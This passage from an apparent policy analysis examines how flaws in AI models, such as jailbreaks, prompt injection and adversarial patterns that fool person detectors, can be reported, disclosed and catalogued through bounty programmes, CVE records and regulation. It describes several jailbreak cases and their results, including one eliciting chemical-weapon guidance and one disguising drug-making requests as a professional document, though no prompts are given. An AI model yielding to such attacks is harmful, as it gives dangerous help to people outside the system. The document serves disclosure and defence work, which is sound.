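This note has no CVE ID either. IDs would not have supplied the missing facts, because a CNA would have needed answers from the same suppliers to list when each service stopped being vulnerable. However, CERT/CC showed that an outside coordinator can notify competing suppliers about one flaw and publish on a fixed date even if most of them do not respond.

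### Judging a report by the model's own documents

Coordinated flaw disclosure (CFD) tries to adapt the disclosure process to models. Cattell and Ghosh set it out in 2024, and Kaffee joined them for the published version. Their reasoning underlies AI Village's scheme for numbering "flaws". They start from the fact that everyone expects models to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is therefore useless to its maker, but a report of an easy way to get any email past it is valuable.

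The CVE Program applies one definition of a vulnerability to all products, while Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD) defines a flaw as a violation of what the developer has stated about the particular system. The developer publishes these statements in an extended model card, a document that describes the model and has sections on intent and scope.

"Intent" covers what the system is for, preferably with measurable targets. One of Cattell and Ghosh's examples is a malware detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and a false-negative rate of 10 per cent for each customer with more than 100 machines. "Scope" lists known problems that the developer can't or won't resolve in the next year. An image model's card might list certain adversarial examples as a known vulnerability and state that nobody should use the model for sensitive applications.

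Suppose the supplier promises, in the card for the shop's detector, that it will find people whatever they are wearing. A researcher could report a violation by submitting pictures of the shirt and the detector's wrong outputs. The supplier might reject the report on technical grounds, because it was out of scope, or because the pictures were an unfair sample. The researcher could then appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the supplier's confidential test data without disclosing it.

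If the card lists printed patterns as a known weakness, the researcher has nothing to report, but the shop is warned before it buys. That warning doesn't depend on a patch or a publication date, which makes CFD a better fit than ordinary disclosure for a flaw that will stay unpatched.

A developer writes its own card and could exclude everything. But exclusions are public, and a card saying that the person detector shouldn't be relied on to detect thieves would hurt sales. Vague cards are probably the bigger danger. Cattell and Ghosh note that many models have no public card, that existing cards vary widely, and that Mistral's was too sparse to use in this way. The shirt also wouldn't count as a flaw under a card that promises only an average error rate.

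CFD would also keep the examples from an accepted report and automatically rerun them periodically. For a hosted model, this would show whether the supplier had changed anything and whether the flaw had come back. But a supplier could pass these tests by training the model on those examples, so the system would also need new variants of the attack.

### One report for everyone affected

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025), which grew out of a workshop on outside testing of AI, addresses the problem of multiple suppliers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the workshop's participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and better infrastructure for sharing researchers' findings. Some of the same people had already argued for legal protection for good-faith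 research.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most forms asked for the model's name but not its version or how the reporter had accessed it, although developers said they needed those details. The means of access matters because a jailbreak that works on a company's website may fail through its API, where the filters or hidden instructions can differ.

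The group also found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models may well have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI is a free reporting tool released in July 2026. Its form has about 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those relevant to the case. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It does not accept reports of that material and directs people to the authorities instead, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. For other flaws, it produces a machine-readable report, suggests which developers, databases and coordinators should receive it, and lets the reporter choose among them.

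FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its launch and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes to future research. The tool's connections include the system CERT/CC uses for ordinary vulnerabilities. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project and works at the institute that houses CERT/CC, says that her organisation can issue both CVE IDs and vulnerability notes for the reports it receives. The two jailbreak notes suggest that it may prefer to issue vulnerability notes.

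Researchers who report flaws on standard forms still face legal risk. Testing whether a chatbot will produce forbidden content usually breaks the company's usage rules, and in the United States security researchers spent years seeking protection from an anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Companies can offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to pursue people who test in good faith. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found safe harbours in 67 per cent of disclosure policies that mention AI and 18 per cent of those that don't. But a jailbreaker may have no protection if the safe harbour covers only testing within the policy's scope and jailbreaks fall outside it.

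### Britain's advice on safeguard bypasses

In September 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre published advice on programmes for finding ways past a model's safeguards. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the work as a test of how far methods from cybersecurity can help. The agencies distinguished programmes that pay for reports from those that only accept them. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* traces the advice partly to AISI's experience helping to judge a Gray Swan attack competition.

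The agencies want a company to have mature security and disclosure processes before it invites these reports, because otherwise it may mishandle them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists their other recommendations, which are to define clearly what counts as success, deal with known weaknesses before the launch, and make reports easy to reproduce and track, for example with unique IDs. These would presumably be the programme's own IDs, which a finder and a supplier can use to discuss a case but which a customer's scanner would not recognise.

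The agencies also warned that sorting reports could be expensive and that running a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They did not settle how to judge severity without knowing where people will use the model, how to handle attacks that transfer between models, or how public a programme should be. Companies have since made very different choices about how public to make their programmes.

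### What bounty programmes accept

Bounty programmes mostly pay for attacks that cross a familiar security boundary. Ten of the 14 policies that address prompt injection accept it, but only 3 of the 11 that address jailbreaks accept them. OpenAI's vulnerability policy excludes jailbreaks. The company raised its top bug bounty reward to $172,000 in November 2026, Pogorelec reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Microsoft's bounty for language models excluded prompt injection unless it exposed other users' privileged information, according to Cattell and Ghosh. Microsoft has also listed adversarial inputs, which it defines as those that produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output".

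Google gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks. The first is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, a consistent position for a security team. The second is that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". This second reason is a bad one for refusing a report, since people who rely on the model may want to know about a flaw even if Google can't remove it. It is a better reason not to pay for every report. If retraining against one jailbreak leaves others working, a company that pays for each working prompt could go on paying indefinitely.

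Companies can limit the cost by paying only for universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, dispute Google's pessimism because some methods let a company block a class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. That would justify paying for the first report of a class, though blocking one class would not stop the next.

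Both have a personal interest in the matter. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. In August 2026 they found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak. The table compares those two companies' programmes with Google's and that of 0DIN, which Mozilla founded in 2024.

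| Programme | Model behaviour it accepts | What may become public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons bounty | Jailbreaks that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Nothing without consent |
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | The same | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that give help with cyberattacks (unpaid) | Findings, once the finder and Anthropic have agreed on timing |
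| Google, AI bounty | Three of four kinds of prompt attack, but not jailbreaks | Findings in scope |
| 0DIN | Jailbreaks of any company's model | A summary; full prompts go to paying customers |

Anthropic's two programmes treat similar discoveries very differently. To report a jailbreak about biological weapons, a researcher must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without an NDA and may tell other affected companies. Quartz reported that Anthropic announced the cyber programme, which runs on the bounty platform HackerOne, when Fable 5 returned after the dispute with the US government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference. Pressure may explain the timing, but secrecy is also easier to justify for working pathogen instructions than for most cyber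 jailbreaks, because no software patch can protect the people who would be exposed.

0DIN takes a third approach to disclosure. One of its records, *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "API System Instructions" Tactic*, describes a jailbreak that got models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and X to produce detailed dangerous instructions. 0DIN dates the disclosure to 19 March 2025 and published the record 240 days later, on 14 November. The public page lists the models, a general description and scores for how well the attack worked. Paying subscribers to 0DIN's feed also get the full prompts, variants of them and signatures for detecting them. The subscriptions pay for the research and help customers defend themselves, but a small business that runs the same model without subscribing gets only the public summary.

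Competitions are another way to report flaws. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for people who develop ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

### Publication or secrecy when the flaw stays open

The case for secrecy is strongest when a jailbreak gets a model to help with mass-casualty weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and they oppose publishing a powerful jailbreak before the developer has blocked it. If the model is downloadable, a complete prompt could remain useful to an attacker as long as anyone keeps a copy of the weights.

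Secrecy protects people only until attackers find the flaw themselves. Suppose someone else has a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a given jailbreak. The chance of discovery is then 27 per cent over a three-month embargo and 92 per cent over two years. An embargo that ends with a patch can be short enough to be worth the risk. If the patch never comes, attackers will probably find the flaw eventually, and the embargo will then mainly keep it from people who could have defended themselves.

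The rate of rediscovery is unknown and must vary a great deal, but there are signs that it can be high. When one jailbreak of Fable 5 made headlines in June 2026, 0DIN claimed to have eleven others that already worked. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public, and suppressing one prompt achieves little when so many others can be found this way.

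How much publication helps customers depends on the attack. A company that learns its email assistant is still open to prompt injection can stop it from sending messages without approval. A shop that learns about the shirt can post an employee at the door. A company whose chatbot will give a determined user forbidden instructions has less to gain, because the harm falls on outsiders. Disclosure then mainly serves governments, which may need to know what people can get from a model, and other developers whose models share the flaw.

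Suppliers also respond to publicity, and sometimes to little else. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is part of the reason, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence later. They are speculating about motive, but a fixed publication date would make silence less attractive whatever its cause. Publicity can also produce a poor response. The outcry over Fable 5 led to a more open reporting channel, but it also led to customers losing access to the model over a jailbreak whose severity experts disputed.

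NDAs with no end date remove the pressure altogether. Anthropic's covers "even resolved" jailbreaks, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a researcher bound by one may not be allowed to warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. Some skilled people have declined to take part for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share such information with each other, but how much they share is not public.

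Treating the prompt and the existence of the flaw as separate secrets would remove much of the conflict. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let an NDA cover full prompts and harmful outputs indefinitely, but allow researchers to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers at once. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports, notify all affected companies at the same time, and publish how long each took to respond. For flaws with no fix, the clearinghouse would need to set a fixed disclosure deadline, as CERT/CC did for a note that included no statement from six of the seven suppliers.

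A CVE record could fit such an arrangement because it needs a public reference but not a working exploit. A record for the shirt could warn people running YOLO v2 without including the file to print. A jailbreak reported under one of the current weapons bounties could not get a record this way, because the finder is not allowed to publish anything it could link to.

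## Whether mass assignment would clarify or overwhelm

Spring and colleagues reasoned that if flaws in trained models received CVE IDs, every machine-learning system would have open IDs from the day of its release, because as of 2020 an attacker who knew a model's defences could defeat any trained model. They wrote that such mass assignment is "not necessarily a negative thing", because it would make clear to both machine-learning researchers and security staff that using these models where security matters takes careful thought.

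The claim that an informed attacker can defeat every model is still nearly true, although the best models of 2026 resist attack in most tests. It is less certain that every attackable model is vulnerable, because a vulnerability needs a security policy that somebody can violate, and a museum's photo sorter that takes no input from strangers hardly has one. Some vulnerabilities also don't get an ID. Spring and colleagues themselves exclude flaws that a supplier finds and fixes before release, flaws that nobody can fix separately from another flaw, and models that exist only briefly, such as the intermediate versions during training. It would be more accurate to conclude that most models that stay in use and take input from strangers would have an open ID, which is still a great many models.

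The CVE catalogue has no "open" status. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an ID can be reserved, published or rejected. An ID is open only from the point of view of an owner whose product is on the affected list and who can install nothing that would take it off the list. For a model flaw with no fix, every owner would be in that position for as long as they used the model.

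### What a label on every model would tell people

Mass assignment would most obviously help buyers. A shop owner who looks up two camera systems today finds the buffer overflow in one of them but no mention, for either system, of shirts that evade detection. If both detectors had an ID for evasion, the owner would at least learn that such attacks exist.

But the owner would learn nothing about which system to buy, which is close to NVIDIA's complaint that model CVEs only add noise. If a share p of products carries a label, finding it on a particular product provides log₂(1/p) bits of information. When every detector has the label, p is 1 and the information is zero. If a printed pattern defeats half of the detectors on sale, a record of that pattern provides one bit, which helps the buyer choose between them.

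The universal label is a little more informative when the owner doesn't know what is inside a product. If one camera in four contains a trained model, an ID for evasion provides two bits of information by revealing that a particular camera contains one, which sellers of proprietary products rarely disclose. A list of the product's components would provide the same information without implying that someone should install a patch.

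Spring and colleagues put more weight on communication between machine-learning researchers and security teams. They describe a CVE ID as a "boundary object", something that people from different fields can recognise and use even if they disagree about much else. The two groups needed one because they can use the same term to mean different things. Researchers on adversarial examples use "threat model" to mean a mathematical statement of what an attacker is allowed to do, such as changing each pixel by a small amount, while security teams use it to mean the result of an investigation into what attackers actually do.

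An ID would probably confuse researchers at first. They had published more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples between 2014 and 2020, and they would wonder why anyone was assigning IDs to the problem now. Spring and colleagues expected this, but thought the ensuing conversations might build some trust. They cited the precedent of medical device makers, who learned to handle vulnerability reports through years of contact with security teams, with help from regulators and a dedicated industry group. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2020. A few well-chosen records can start such conversations as well as thousands can, and CERT/CC has since published notes on jailbreaks, government testers work with AI companies, and bounty programmes pay for prompt injection, all without mass assignment.

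An ID also gives people a fixed label for filing mitigations. Security teams do this with ordinary flaws they can't patch immediately. For example, the usual advice for SMB, a file-sharing protocol with a long history of flaws, is to make it reachable only from a trusted local network. Spring and colleagues thought IDs could help owners track which measures their machine-learning systems needed. The advice filed under an ID for gradient descent could only be general, but an ID for a particular detector could include a specific measure, such as using infrared cameras.

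CVE-2017-5753, the ID for one of the Spectre flaws, is a good precedent from outside machine learning. The flaw let a program read memory it shouldn't by exploiting the way modern processors guess what to compute next. It affected nearly every fast processor and no patch removed the cause, but the ID was useful for years because suppliers could list their mitigations under it. Linux can report which of them are active on a given machine. A model's mitigations are harder to list this way because most depend on the application and the building around it, and a supplier can't state in a record whether, for example, a shop has posted an employee at the door.

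Two further arguments depend on whether an ID is embarrassing. Supporters can hope that suppliers with unresolved IDs will work harder on robustness. Spring and colleagues feared that researchers would find an ID embarrassing and stop sharing trained models. But if every detector has an ID, no supplier looks worse than its rivals, so both effects would be weak. They would be much stronger if assignment were uneven, which it probably would be. A laboratory that shared its weights would get more IDs than a company that won't reveal which model it uses, because anyone can download the laboratory's model and find its flaws, while the company's is harder to test.

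The most practical objection to mass assignment is that system owners would have no way to act on the information. Spring and colleagues considered this outcome, in which people would know exactly which systems were open to which attacks, with "nothing for anyone to do about it". They then called that description a bit too dramatic, since an owner can still decide whether the system is worth the risk and limit what it has access to. That is a fair reply for an email assistant, which can lose its permission to send messages. It is a weaker reply for a shop's person detector, which has fewer permissions to remove.

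### What an open ID sets off

Suppose a chain of shops has 200 cameras running the same detector and scans its network every month. An ID for the camera overflow produces 200 findings, the chain installs the new firmware, and the next scan is clean. If the scanner could recognise the detector, an ID for the shirt would produce 200 findings every month. The security team would eventually write an exception, in which a manager accepts the risk, and set the scanner to hide the findings.

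One such exception does no harm, but five open IDs on each of 40 products would mean 200 exceptions, and few managers would read the last one as carefully as the first. Hiding a finding also means nobody gets an alert when a better detector comes out.

Some owners also face legal deadlines. For US federal civilian agencies, these come from CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive issued in June whose timelines apply from 7 December. It replaced a rule that gave every recent flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue the same 14-day deadline. The new directive sets out four yes-or-no questions: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw's CVE ID is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate every step, and whether the attacker gains total control. CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE ID, and each agency answers the first itself.

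Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains how the 16 possible combinations lead to deadlines of three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. In the most serious cases, the agency must also check within those three days whether anyone has already broken in. The table applies the questions to three flaws, using plausible answers where CISA has published none.

| Flaw | Publicly exposed | In KEV | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
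|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow in a camera on the internet | Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Off-topic answers from a public chatbot | Yes | No | Yes | Partial | Probably 60 days or less |
| Shirt, with the camera on an internal network | No | No | No | Partial | Next upgrade |

The shirt would cause an agency very little trouble. "Publicly exposed" means reachable from outside over the network, so a camera doesn't count just because passers-by can walk up to it. The agency could wait until the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, as described in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The new detector would presumably be vulnerable to some other shirt, and the ID would stay open until the following upgrade.

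The chatbot is a bigger problem. Tenable lists a 60-day deadline for an automatable flaw that gives an attacker partial control of a system that isn't exposed, and the deadline for an exposed system is unlikely to be longer. The agency can't meet that deadline by patching if no fix exists. It could disconnect the chatbot from the internet, which the directive accepts as a reason for a longer deadline, but then the public couldn't use it. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the guidance doesn't address vulnerabilities without a patch. Agencies that have severe difficulty with a particular patch should contact CISA.

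FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, explicitly lets suppliers mitigate a flaw instead of fully remediating it, provided that attackers can no longer automate an exploit or reach the flaw from the internet. A flaw in an email assistant that can't send anything without approval might qualify. However, FedRAMP also requires suppliers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't, so the many retries a jailbreak needs wouldn't count in the supplier's favour.

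Most model flaws could not enter CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE ID, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear action for the owner to take. CISA defines exploitation as running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, or trying to. Wearing a printed shirt to fool a person detector doesn't involve running such code, and neither does persuading a chatbot to write a threatening letter. Prompt injection that makes an agent run an attacker's program would meet that definition.

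The criteria contain a severe remedy for that last case. CISA wrote them for the earlier directive, which required agencies to apply the supplier's update or, if the product could not be updated, remove it from their networks. If the same approach still applies, an exploited flaw in an agent with no available update could force agencies to switch the agent off. Nothing else in the federal texts comes as close to making a product unsellable. The directive doesn't forbid agencies to buy products with open CVE IDs, and it binds contractors only through their contracts. According to Tenable, CISA's early analysis of one large agency found that only 1 per cent of vulnerability instances fell into the three-day group and more than 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade.

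### Could an open ID make a product unsellable in Europe?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, governs the connected hardware and software that companies put on the market, including the shop's camera. It also covers any cloud processing that the maker provides and the product needs to work. A chatbot that exists only as a website is mostly outside its scope.

The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available, so no final report is due if neither becomes available.

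The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't mention CVE IDs, so a maker can't avoid the reporting duty by not requesting one. It also lacks CISA's condition that somebody must have run malicious code. If a camera maker had reliable evidence that burglars were using a printed shirt to evade its detector, the maker would struggle to justify not reporting it.

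Under the Act as adopted, the bar on sales is due to apply from 11 December 2027. Products must then have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. A vulnerability is "exploitable" if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. Read literally, this rules out the shop's detector, because the weakness is public and a shop is a practical operating condition. It would also rule out nearly every other person detector, whether or not anyone had assigned CVE IDs.

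The legislators probably didn't intend this. The requirement applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the maker's own risk assessment, and a maker who thinks a requirement doesn't apply must justify this in the product's documentation. The Act's preamble mentions adversarial attacks as something to consider when assessing the risks of high-risk AI systems, which would make little sense if vulnerability to them always barred a sale. The EU's separate AI Act similarly requires measures against adversarial examples in high-risk systems where appropriate, but doesn't require immunity.

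The answer probably depends on what the maker sells the camera for. If it counts visitors to help the shop plan its staffing, one missed visitor does no harm, and the maker can explain why. If the maker sells the same detector as a burglar alarm, an attack that hides burglars defeats the product's purpose, and the maker would need a second sensor or some other mitigation to make a convincing case.

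A CVE ID would matter mainly as evidence. A maker could hardly claim ignorance of a flaw when a public record names its product. Fines for breaking the Act's main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mass assignment would put every maker in that position at once, which might push regulators towards the more lenient reading, since the strict one would force those products off the market. Private contracts are less flexible. If a contract forbids any open CVE ID in delivered products, it would have to be changed before the customer could buy a product whose model has a CVE ID for an unfixable flaw.

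### How much room the catalogue has

Spring and colleagues compared their proposal with the about 20,000 CVE IDs that CNAs assigned in 2019. CNAs now publish almost that many in a month. The figures below come from the monthly counts in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), an open dataset from the research institute Epoch AI.

| Period | CVE records published | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28,312 | 78 |
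| 2024 | 39,718 | 109 |
| 2025 | 47,801 | 131 |
| January to November 2026 | 106,057 | 318 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 574 |

In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reported a forecast of the year's CVE total. The catalogue passed that forecast in September.

The increase comes from flaws in ordinary software, many of them found with AI, not from flaws in AI models. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted searching (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). No single company accounts for the increase. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVE IDs by 9 November, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. The growth did not begin with AI either, as Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that the monthly count had already started rising faster in October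 2022.

Under a sensible counting rule, models would hardly affect the total number of IDs. Giving each of 100 well-known models one ID per class of attack would produce 500 IDs, which would take less than a day to publish at November's rate. Separate IDs for each version would raise the number to 2,000, which would take three and a half days. By contrast, publishing one ID for every public model on Hugging Face would take 14 years at the same rate.

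The total is a poor measure of the work, though. Spring and colleagues expected most records for trained models to get a "critical" score, because CVSS assumes the worst reasonable use. People read critical records first, and the catalogue gained 1,439 of them in November, so 500 more would equal about a third of that month's number. CISA would also have to answer its three questions for each ID, which would mean testing the model, and probably retesting it after every update.

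Few people have time for mass assignment. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's forum in July 2026. In its survey, some reported receiving at least ten times as many reports as before, and many described backlogs and burnout. The worst bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to working out which reports were genuine, new and important. Crude machine-written reports had begun to give way to ones that looked professional even when they were wrong. Daniel Larson of CISA described flaws in abandoned projects for which no CNA was clearly responsible. Anyone trying to assign an identifier to gradient descent would face a similar difficulty.

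Organisations are also behind on fixing known flaws. Tenable cites Verizon's finding that they fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier.

Institutions have responded by choosing what to look at. In April, NIST decided to prioritize exploited flaws and important software, so most records for models would probably wait for the machine-readable product names that scanners need. Scanners would therefore never match many of the IDs to a product. CISA stopped publishing its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*). In the same month, it published a framework for improving the quality of CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

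The CVE Program's pilot for frontier AI companies is another attempt to control the flow of IDs. For a six-month trial period, it lets these companies become CNAs for flaws that their systems find in other organisations' software. A person must validate each finding. If the supplier is a CNA, the AI company must leave the assignment to it. Otherwise the company must contact the supplier, and can assign an ID after 72 hours if no other CNA has. The company should also propose a fix or mitigation where feasible. It must not assign an ID if the only installations an attacker could reach are unsupported or have no real-world importance.

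The pilot doesn't cover weaknesses in the companies' own models, but its conditions show what the Program now expects from anyone who files records in bulk. Those conditions would be hard to meet in a mass assignment to models. Whoever filed 500 records would need reproducible evidence for each model, a range of affected versions, and some idea of what the owner should do.

### Is a bigger catalogue a bigger problem?

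In a talk at the July forum called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the CVE Program exists to solve a naming problem. He said more names mostly show that more organisations are finding and reporting flaws that used to go undocumented, and that only a small fraction of flaws ever require urgent action. He thought talk of a tsunami led managers and suppliers to make bad decisions, and that people should measure exploitation and repairs rather than the size of the catalogue.

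Some evidence supports him. The Next Web reports that VulnCheck found the number of published CVE IDs grew 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while the number of exploited flaws grew 10 per cent. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck traced to AI-assisted discovery.

Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, a 67 per cent rise in the monthly rate. By Epoch AI's count, the number of CVE records published per month rose by 79 per cent between the same periods, so on these figures exploitation grew almost as fast as the catalogue. VulnCheck's statement in November that the exploited share was steady at about 1.4 per cent is consistent with this, because if the catalogue doubles and the share holds steady, the number of exploited flaws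 doubles too. The risk may therefore have risen, even though Gamblin is right that most new records need no urgent action.

Mass assignment of CVE IDs to models would do little harm except where a contract or patching rule attaches a duty to each ID. CISA's new directive loosens that duty by letting agencies defer fixing most flaws, and if more rules did the same, IDs for flaws that can't be fixed would do less harm. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) passes on similar advice, that owners should plan security work around how much software they run rather than how many CVE IDs appear.

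However, Gamblin's argument doesn't justify giving every model its own identifier. People need names to tell things apart. CWE-1039 already names the general weakness, and 500 more identifiers would help only if the records differed in a way that mattered to someone.

Another speaker, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One, recommended that engineers fix a flaw without debating whether it is exploitable, since the debate can take longer than the repair. AI writes many of the bank's fixes, and about 80 per cent of those need no changes from human reviewers. This approach may be the best available way to handle a large number of ordinary flaws, but it doesn't work for flaws that have no fix, because engineers can then only assess whether they are exploitable.

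### Linux numbers almost any relevant bug fix

Mass assignment has already happened with the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system. Its maintainers became a CNA in February 2024 and began assigning IDs to thousands of bug fixes that developers had copied into older supported versions. Epoch AI singles this out as a cause of the high counts in 2024 and 2025.

The team's reasoning resembles the argument for assigning IDs to flaws in models. Its documentation explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, often without this being evident when the bug is fixed, so the team errs on the side of assigning an ID. Because Linux runs in everything from phones to power stations, the team leaves users to decide whether a given flaw matters to them. A CNA that assigned IDs to flaws in general-purpose models would also have to leave that decision to users.

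In July 2026 the team published 432 IDs in two days. In SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026), Jan Schaumann, chief information security architect at the internet company Akamai, argued that reviewing and patching each flaw individually was becoming impractical, and that CVE IDs might not be the best way to track the kernel's security changes. He suggested either dealing with critical flaws as they emerged or updating every machine once a week. He acknowledged that large organisations would find even that difficult because of long testing procedures and contractual obligations.

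The kernel team also recommends installing the latest stable release instead of picking out individual fixes. For an organisation that can do this, the number of IDs hardly matters. If it updates weekly, it installs 52 releases a year whether the team has published 500 IDs or 5,000, and each release includes the fixes released up to that date.

Updating does not remedy model flaws as it does kernel flaws. The kernel team normally assigns an ID only once a fix is in a stable release, so administrators can fix the flaw by updating. An organization that installed a new detector every week would have a different set of weaknesses each time, and would still need to judge every open ID separately. If 432 kernel flaws with a common remedy can overwhelm experienced administrators, 432 model flaws without one would be considerably harder to manage.

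### Cloud flaws with nothing to install

A different objection is that an ID is pointless if the customer has nothing to do. One test of this is the CVE IDs that Microsoft and Google have issued since 2024 for cloud flaws already fixed on their own servers.

Security teams might reasonably resent a record that requires no action, because someone still has to open it to find that out. Microsoft and Google limited this problem from the start by promising IDs only for critical flaws. Microsoft's records also include a standard statement that it has fully mitigated the flaw and customers don't need to do anything. Google uses the CVE Program's tag for products that exist only as hosted services, so customers' software can separate these records from those that require a patch.

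An ID can therefore be useful purely as information, as the one for the Copilot leak was. A record about a hosted chatbot could be useful in the same way, and a similar tag could keep a model flaw that has no fix from entering the patching queue.

Microsoft publishes records of cloud flaws once attackers can no longer use them, so it can describe the flaws freely and rarely has to update the records. A model supplier, however, would be describing a weakness that attackers could still use, and would have to revise the record whenever a new version, filter or attack changed what customers should do about it.

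## Other ways to record weaknesses in models

If CNAs don't assign CVE IDs to each model, people need some other way to learn about the models' weaknesses. For example, 0DIN tested 19 models from nine suppliers with a jailbreak that disguises a request for instructions on making an illegal drug as a professional document. AVID (2026), the AI Vulnerability Database, lists a score for each model. The scores range from 50 to 95, and a higher score means a more successful attack. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 all scored 91. A CNA that considered the jailbreak a vulnerability would probably have to assign three CVE IDs for those three models alone. Several other schemes could record the jailbreak, and they would reach quite different people.

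### Entries for types of mistake

Three entries in CWE, the list of flaw types, matter most for models. The oldest dates from March 2018. According to MITRE's *CWE-1039*, it applies to a product that uses machine learning or something similar to recognise images, sound or other complex inputs, but doesn't properly handle inputs an attacker has built to mislead it. CWE-1426, from July 2024, applies to a product that uses generative AI without adequately checking that the output follows its rules on security, content or privacy. CWE-1427 followed in November 2024. GCVE's *CWE-1427* defines the mistake as building a prompt from outside data so that the model can't distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions.

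A developer can use these entries as a checklist when designing a product. CWE-1039 also lists possible mitigations, such as training on adversarial examples, comparing the answers of several models, and calling in a person when the model's confidence is abnormal. Another is to reveal less detail about the model's output. That would have helped Proofpoint, whose published spam scores let researchers copy its filter. But MITRE doesn't rank the mitigations or say which withstand adaptive attacks. The list still includes defensive distillation, a training method that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017.

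The boundaries between the entries are unclear. MITRE gives jailbreaking a chatbot as an example in CWE-1039 and describes jailbreaks as "better known as prompt injection attacks". The two attacks are different, and prompt injection has its own entry. CWE-1039 has no more specific entries below it, and MITRE advises assigning it to a real vulnerability only after careful review. The entry's one listed example is a biometric login that accepts spoofed input, much like the Face ID flaw.

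Some of this may improve in CWE 5.0. In September, MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced that the new version would have AI-specific development phases and a way to mark overlapping entries. MITRE currently has to file inadequate training data under "Architecture and Design" because the existing phases come from ordinary software development.

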